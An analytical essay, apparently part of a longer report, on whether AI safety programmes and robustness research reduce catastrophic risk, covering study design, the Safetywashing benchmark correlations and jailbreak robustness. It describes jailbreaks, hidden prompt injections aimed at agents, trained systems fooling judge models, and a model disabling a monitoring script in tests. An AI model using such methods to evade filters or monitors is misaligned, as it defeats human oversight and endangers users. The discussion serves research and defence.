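The commenter has the stronger argument. The factor of two is itself one of the practitioners' guesses, so it can't show that the guesses are unimportant. The Center's point is stronger when the social is compared with paying a scientist. The social scores about 170 times higher, so it would still come out ahead if its real effect were 100 times smaller than assumed. The competition scores only 2.3 times higher than paying a scientist.

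### Later measurements

The Center for AI Safety does not appear to have published a measurement of the shift since then. Its *Field Building* page lists the 2022 workshop and the trojan competition among past projects. In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported 51 submissions to a new NeurIPS workshop, more than 200 researchers at two socials, and 120 researchers registered for a competition to design safety benchmarks. It also reported that its computing cluster had supported 109 papers in total. These figures measure activity, and the Center did not report in the review how many researchers had changed topic.

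Others have reused the QARY without measuring its most important input. Holton, who wrote Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp, compared the camp with the Center's programmes by assuming that each new safety researcher produces 10 QARYs. The camp would then produce 333 QARYs per $1 million, slightly fewer than the trojan competition. But under the Center's discount rate, a whole career of average robustness research comes to only about 4.5 QARYs. The assumed recruit must therefore be more able than average or do more relevant work, and the comparison depends on how much more.

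*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that past programmes have had "large and predictable effects" on people who now work on AI safety. It cites many conversations and the funder's career surveys. The surveys largely leave out people who went through the same programmes and then did something else, so they are a weak basis for predicting an effect.

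In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, the organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of research hackathons, offered to share unpublished, anonymised surveys of participants' attitudes before and after the event. They also had 70 answers to a survey about which arguments had converted people. The Center wanted before-and-after data of this kind, although a change over one weekend may not last.

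*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), the most thorough recent check, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and none had specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal investigations of the programme's impact but had never published them. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, published its own assessment after seeing the audit and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

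### What a better study would record

Organisers should publish a dated definition of a shift before anyone looks at the results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publications as a second. This definition suits a fellowship for newcomers but would not work for robustness researchers, many of whom would meet it on the day they joined.

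For them, the main outcome could be whether at least half of a person's papers in a chosen period mainly concern catastrophic risk. Three years is a sensible minimum for the follow-up, since a paper can take a year to write and publish. Under the Center's 20% discount, a follow-up of that length would also capture about half the value of a lasting shift.

Organisers would record each person's papers from the three years before the programme, and ask everyone the same questions about risk at the start and end of the study. The questions should cover how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. Applicants should know that the people choosing participants will not see their answers, so that they have no reason to exaggerate.

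Coders could then put the papers through the blind check for relabelling described earlier, with participants' names also hidden. Even careful coders make mistakes, which usually make an effect look smaller. If they miss a fifth of the relevant researchers and wrongly include 5% of the others, a real difference of 2 percentage points will appear as 1.5.

Counting placements can also overstate the benefit to the field. Thomas-Walters points out that when an alumnus takes a safety job, someone equally good might otherwise have taken it. A study could ask the employer who else was in the final round and what it would have done without that applicant. This problem is smaller for a professor who changes topic within an existing lab, since the professor doesn't take a job another candidate could have had.

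### Finding people to compare

Application scores allow a more exact version of the near-miss comparison suggested earlier for the Open Phil fellowship. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Someone who scores 69 is probably very similar to someone who scores 71, but only the second gets a place. The evaluator plots the share of applicants who later work on catastrophic risk against their score, and fits one line to the scores below 70 and another to the rest. If the first line reaches 20% at the cutoff and the second starts at 28%, the programme's estimated effect on applicants near the cutoff is 8 percentage points. This is called a *regression discontinuity* design.

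There is some evidence that scores are imprecise. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers and later revised the ratings. The average change was close to zero, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers was first rated "below average".

The design may not suit MATS because, according to Kidd, mentors rather than staff choose the fellows, so there may be no single cutoff to analyse. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good objected that its bootcamps exist mainly for the best three participants in a cohort of about 15, who are far above the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. That is plausible, but a study of people near the cutoff can't confirm it. Programmes would also need applicants' consent,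 or another legal basis, to use old scores for research. Future applicants could give consent through a checkbox on the application form.

A lottery gives a clearer answer. A programme could admit its few strongest applicants directly and draw lots among the next group, where the ranking is mostly noise. Kidd objected to randomising MATS places because he thinks human-level AI may be only a few years away, every cohort counts, and the volunteer mentors want to work with the best people they can find. The objection is reasonable for MATS but weak for a conference social, which has no mentors and where missing one evening would do little harm to anyone.

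Socials and open competitions don't reject people, so the Center's three programmes need something like a lottery to create a comparison group. Invitations could be randomised, but most researchers ignore them, as Gates's reply rate showed. If 5% of invited people attend an event, and attending raises their chance of shifting by 10 percentage points, the rate among everyone invited rises by only half a point. It is much more efficient to ask who wants to come, announce that places are limited, and draw lots among those who say yes.

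Organisers could use the same method to test the effect of hearing the argument. Everyone who signs up for a robustness workshop would get the same technical sessions, and organisers would randomly assign each person to an extra hour on either catastrophic risk or technical material. Both groups would have chosen the same event, so a later difference in their research would be evidence about the argument's effect.

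### How many researchers a study needs

Let p₁ be the share of people who shift without the programme and p₂ the share who shift with it. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. With equal groups chosen by lot, each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Suppose 10% of robustness researchers would move to catastrophic risk anyway and a programme raises this to 12%. Then n is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,840 people in each group. The number depends on the base rate and, much more strongly, on the size of the effect:

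| Without the programme | With the programme | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 2,210 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 60% | 80% | 80 |

The fourth row is closest to what the Center assumed about its trojan competition. If each year's competition had 200 entrants and the Center compared them with 200 similar people, confirming the assumption would take almost two centuries. No practitioner could have noticed an effect that small from experience.

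The last two rows are more encouraging. Many fellowships are much longer and more intensive than a competition, and a study with 200 people in each group could detect an increase from 10% to 20% in the share who shift. A small study can also rule out large effects. If 24 of 200 participants and 20 of 200 others shift, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +8. This is consistent with the programme having no effect, but a claim that it shifts a fifth of its participants would be very hard to defend.

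Good records of what people studied before the programme reduce the sample needed. If what they studied before correlates at 0.8 with what they study afterwards, adjusting for it cuts the sample by about 64%, from 3,840 people in each group to roughly 1,400. That is still far more than one social or workshop attracts.

Pooling several programmes would give a larger sample, and Thomas-Walters recommends it. If 20 fellowships each contributed the 20 people they only just admitted and the 20 they only just rejected, there would be 400 people in each group every year. One year's data would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 17%, if admission near the cutoff is as good as random. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take almost ten years, and the fellowships would probably have changed a lot by then. A pooled result would also average over different programmes, so it could hide one that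 works well among several that don't.

The sample must also be larger if rejected applicants find another programme. If a fifth of them attend one that is equally effective, the figure for the rejected group rises from 10% to 10.4%, compared with 12% for the accepted group. The sample needed in each group then rises from 3,840 to about 6,100.

The choice between safety-adjacent and open framing is even harder to test, because framing affects both who attends and who shifts. In a hypothetical trial, 5,000 researchers receive an invitation that mentions only robustness, and another 5,000 receive one that mentions extinction. In the first group, 6% attend and the event causes 5% of attendees to shift, or 15 people. In the second, 2% attend and the event causes 12% of attendees to shift, or 12 people. If 2% of each group of 5,000 would have shifted anyway, chance alone would typically change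 the difference between the groups by about 15 people. The event's effects differ by only 3 people, so the organisers could not tell which framing had worked better.

They could learn the first half of the answer quickly, though. Telling an attendance rate of 6% from one of 2% takes fewer than 400 invitations of each kind, which is feasible at a single conference. For the second half, many programmes would need to use the same definition of a shift and follow people for years. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project on clearer standards for how its applicants track outcomes. It funds enough of these programmes that it could require a shared definition and a follow-up of rejected applicants as a condition of its grants.

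## If researchers stay in robustness, does their work still reduce catastrophic risk?

If a robustness paper reduced catastrophic risk by the same amount whatever its author believed, funders could fund robustness research without considering researchers' beliefs about that risk. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside, who ran ML Safety Scholars, came close to this position in a 2022 series of essays on an approach they call Pragmatic AI Safety.

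### Problems that anyone can work on

They argue that machine learning progresses when someone turns a vague goal into a number that a computer can calculate, other researchers compete to improve the number, and conferences reward those who succeed. People with no shared purpose have used this process to colour old photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and win at poker. If someone can define part of safety in the same way, these researchers can probably improve it for their usual reasons, such as curiosity or another publication.

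The size of the field also favours this approach. Hendrycks went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and judged about 2% of them related to safety. The two authors wanted more than 30% of all machine-learning research to be related to safety. Persuading a third of the field to worry about extinction looked hopeless when, by their account, many researchers rolled their eyes at the word "alignment". An interesting, well-defined problem might attract leading researchers, but the two doubted that money alone would, because many had chosen universities over better-paid jobs.

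Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research with only an indirect link to catastrophic risk can drift towards goals that no longer matter, especially when the people doing it never shared the original aim. They argued that people who worry about existential risk therefore have to maintain the field and keep checking that its problems are relevant. On this view, a field needs a few such people to choose the problems and many skilled people to solve them. The share of recruits who come to prioritise catastrophic risk would matter less than most organisers assume, but it could not be zero.

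### What motive might add

One argument that motive matters is that it affects which problems researchers choose. Open Philanthropy's staff thought researchers who understood their worries would do more fruitful work, and Field's survey of AI experts gives this some support. Only 47% of respondents said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and fewer knew the more specialised ideas. A researcher who has never heard of scalable oversight is unlikely to choose an experiment because it would help with it.

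But the safety researchers in the same survey knew less than the others about ordinary machine learning, particularly its harder concepts. If people who worry about catastrophic risk tend to understand the risks better than other researchers but the methods less well, it makes sense to divide the work between the two groups.

A commenter on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* makes a more radical objection. Safety research that uses current methods is easier to do, gives quicker feedback and attracts more money than theory, but the commenter calls it "inevitably streetlighting", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. If the real danger lies in problems that are still poorly defined, well-defined ones will draw researchers away from it. Hendrycks and Woodside would answer that nobody can make much progress on a problem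 until it is at least partly measurable, though they accept that speculation about future systems helps people find problems.

Rewards also draw researchers to whatever funders favour. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how a model works internally, became very popular with safety funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a 2024 explanation of its appeal by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Hendrycks has called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. As his essays predicted, incentives do move researchers without changing their beliefs. But a mistake by a few funders can then misdirect hundreds of people who have no strong reason of their own to object.

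Motive can also affect how researchers interpret their results. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring script during a test. A researcher who worries about loss of control may run more tests to find out why, while one who doesn't may record a bug and miss a more serious problem. But Transformer also quotes a group of scientists who warn that concerned researchers may "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". The scientists compare some of this work to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when researchers' hopes influenced what they thought the animals were saying.

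Independent replication would catch both kinds of mistake, but it seems to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 27.8%. Only one person classified the papers.

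The same pilot found no worst-case evaluation in the papers on interpretability or on training models with human feedback. Robustness researchers specialise in this kind of evaluation. Ten papers are too few to establish a gap, but if the gap is real, a sceptical robustness researcher could improve alignment research by trying to break other people's results.

Motive may matter most when a method would mainly make models more powerful, because a researcher who fears catastrophe has a reason to drop it, while one who wants a good publication has a reason to finish it. Hendrycks and Woodside want to rely on measurement instead of motive, so they ask researchers to show by experiment that a method improves safety without also improving general ability. They offered robustness as a good example, because almost no paper on the subject had raised a model's ordinary accuracy.

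### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

That answer works only if the field's tests can distinguish safety from ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for dozens of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Most of the team, including Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety.

They collected scores for 26 language models trained to chat and follow instructions on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that varied most across the models. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the correlation, as a percentage, between the models' ranking by capability and their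 ranking on each safety benchmark.

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 79% for a popular test of how well models satisfy human preferences. A company could improve its results on either by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. The team uses *safetywashing* to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

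The results for robustness depended on the type of test:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Text questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other changes to text | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes to text | 45.8% |
| GCG | Automated jailbreaks found by optimisation | −28.4% |
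| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD | Images altered by optimisation | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |

For the image tests, the team used accuracy on ordinary photographs as the measure of capability.

Better models have largely solved the older benchmarks of difficult text and photographs, but they have not become reliably harder to attack deliberately. They may even have become easier to attack, since the correlations are negative, but the evidence for this is weak. With 26 models, a correlation of −31% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −62% to +8%. A robustness specialist who spent 2024 improving ANLI scores was probably working on a problem that larger models would have solved anyway, unlike a colleague who studied jailbreaks.

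This finding supports Hendrycks and Woodside's demand for measurement, but it also shows how hard it is to define a safety problem well. Take calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One model says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, and another says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, can be written for such answers as

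(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

The first term is zero for both models, but the second is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other. The Brier score therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Its correlation with language models' accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error alone. Talented researchers with no interest in catastrophic risk could spend years improving Brier scores when they should be reducing calibration error.

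Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk can also choose poor measures. Hendrycks, who says he went into AI to reduce existential risk, led the teams that created ImageNet-A and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement whose scores have an 82% correlation with general ability. ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct when it was new, but both benchmarks became largely tests of ability despite his concern about risk. "Safetywashing" also notes that people tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, so a reputation for good motives can hide capability work. It lists grant applications, where the relabelling described earlier occurs, as another source of the problem.

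A high correlation in the study shows that more capable models get better safety scores, but not that research aimed at the benchmark makes models more capable, which is what a funder worried about capability work would want to know. Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark is useful. The study left out trojans, anomaly detection and transparency, which lacked well-established benchmarks, and covered only models available by mid-2024. Its recommendation that researchers report the correlation for each new benchmark is sensible and takes little effort to follow. Its conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" goes well beyond what correlations can establish, since theory may help researchers identify a real danger before anyone can test for it.

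### From altered photographs to dangerous answers

Robustness is a good test of the dispute because its connection to catastrophic risk has changed while many of its researchers stayed in the field. When Hendrycks and colleagues published their roadmap in 2021, much of the research still concerned image classifiers. Aleksander Madry and Dimitris Tsipras, who later received robustness grants from Open Philanthropy, helped make PGD the standard way to train and test robust classifiers. In the version of the PGD test that Ren and colleagues used, the attacker may change each colour value in an image, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to 8 (ε = 8/255).

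The link between those images and mass death was indirect, and one version of it concerns loss of control. Developers may use one neural network to judge whether another system's actions are acceptable. If the second system is trained to score well, its training rewards it for finding inputs that the judge wrongly approves, as an attacker would, so a judge that small changes can fool is a weak safeguard. Critics reply that a truly superhuman judge would not be fooled this way, but developers will probably need judges long before they have one that good.

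Language models made the connection between robustness and catastrophic risk much more direct, because a jailbreak can extract an answer that the developer wanted to withhold, whereas earlier attacks caused a wrong label. The old limit on the perturbation δ also mostly disappears. AI agents gave attackers another way in, because they read emails and web pages and act on what they find, which can include instructions an attacker has hidden there.

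Many methods for attacking image models carried over to language models. Ren and colleagues describe GCG, which searches automatically for text that makes a language model comply, as a direct analogue of the image attack PGD. Nicholas Carlini, Zico Kolter and others published GCG in 2023. Specialists in image attacks could start working on language models without changing their views on extinction risk.

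As models improve, a successful jailbreak can do more harm. Ren and colleagues also tested models for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, with safer models scoring higher. The scores' correlation with capability was −87.5% for biology and −81.1% for chemistry, so more capable models knew considerably more that could be misused. The jailbreak results indicate that these models were no better at protecting that knowledge.

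Companies now treat resistance to jailbreaks as a safeguard against catastrophe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. Such filters help only if they are hard to get around, and making them so is a robustness problem.

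Partial robustness can help a great deal when a company also watches for attacks. In an invented example, an attacker needs k forbidden answers. Each attempt gets past the filter with probability p, and the company notices a failed attempt and closes the account with probability d. The chance of getting all k answers before that happens is

[p / (p + (1 − p)d)]ᵏ.

Suppose an attacker needs ten answers and the company catches the attacker on 5% of failed attempts. If half of all attempts get through, the attacker succeeds 61% of the time. If better defences cut that to one attempt in ten, the attacker succeeds 2% of the time, even though any single answer can still get through. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's argument that safety measures should make attacks harder even when they can't prevent every one.

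The example assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If the attacker finds a jailbreak that works every time, p is 1 and the attacker is certain to succeed. Attackers can also open new accounts or use another company's model. A perfect filter does little good if someone can download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. The benefit of robustness work therefore depends partly on decisions that robustness researchers don't make.

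Commercial interest also reduces the value of a grant, because some of this research would happen without a safety funder. A bank won't let an agent handle payments if a hidden sentence in an invoice can redirect the money, so companies have their own reasons to pay for robust agents. Robustness might also speed up the use of powerful systems by making customers trust them, though Hendrycks and Woodside considered this effect small compared with that of working on capability directly.

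A researcher who stays in robustness may well reduce catastrophic risk, but this depends on which attacks they study. Work on jailbreaks that extract weapons knowledge, or on the reliability of monitoring systems, could clearly help. Another small improvement in resistance to pixel changes of up to 8/255 in photographs is much less likely to, even if the researcher worries about extinction. The QARY model gives each topic a fixed relevance weight, so it can't account for a change like the one in robustness, where jailbreaks made the topic more relevant to catastrophic risk.

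Earlier image research may still have been useful. Hendrycks and Woodside observed that new technology regularly makes machine-learning methods obsolete, while datasets, research communities and trained people tend to survive. This seems true of robustness. Most image defences don't protect a chatbot, but the habit of assuming an intelligent opponent transfers. A funder who supported a robustness student in 2018 may have produced papers of little lasting use but also helped train someone whose skills became important five years later.

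Luck played a large part in this. Few people in 2018 could have predicted that chatbots would make the subject urgent, and funders can't rely on every neighbouring topic becoming urgent in the same way. Researchers' motives may still help when a new danger appears. Someone who follows the debate about catastrophic risk has a reason to move quickly from image robustness to jailbreaks, while an unworried colleague may wait until conferences and grants have made the move attractive.

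### What publications can show

Researchers can also check whether the literature addresses catastrophic risk. For their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential works added 117. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383, or about one in seven.

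The reviewers sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and adversarial attacks were the sixth largest. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes the share explicitly about extinction as very small, and estimates that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

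These results show that most peer-reviewed safety research doesn't need extinction as its stated subject. They are much weaker evidence of what the researchers worry about. The review left out most preprints (papers posted before peer review) and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many people concerned with catastrophic risk publish. Such researchers told David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, that they avoided the usual machine-learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that sort of paper, or were too busy. A search of journals and conferences would miss these researchers even if they were very worried about catastrophic risk.

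Co-authorship could show whether worried and unworried researchers at least work together. The closest large study is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched safety or ethics keywords, where ethics means subjects such as fairness, accountability and bias. A language model then checked the selection, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of these papers matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and the rest both.

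Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about 50% if the two camps had mixed at random. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers. Both figures are lower than the overall percentage because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the total but against each camp separately.

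The division is real but less complete than the study's term "schism" suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 researchers had published work that touched on both subjects. The three percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, so the study apparently left these researchers out or assigned them to a side. The study also emphasizes that the most connected 1% of researchers lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. But the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled at random, so most of that concentration comes from the general structure of research networks, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

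The bigger problem is that the study groups robustness researchers with people who fear extinction. Its safety keywords come from surveys that treat robustness as a core safety subject, so a paper on altered images and a paper on AI takeover can both count as pure safety. If their authors worked together, it would look like a collaboration between two safety researchers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of catastrophic-risk researchers and everyone else. Someone could start with the public lists of fellowship alumni and check how often those alumni write papers with robustness specialists who never attended such a programme.

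Classifying research by its papers can be misleading, because researchers write papers for particular readers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* gives the example of *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 agenda that does not directly discuss existential risk, although its introduction cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and large-scale danger was evidently a key motivation. Someone classifying the agenda by its text could count it as ordinary technical research.

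The ML safety roadmap is similar. Hendrycks later explained that he and his co-authors wrote it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Hendrycks already wanted to prevent an existential catastrophe when the roadmap came out, but readers can't tell from its text whether Carlini had begun to worry about one by then.
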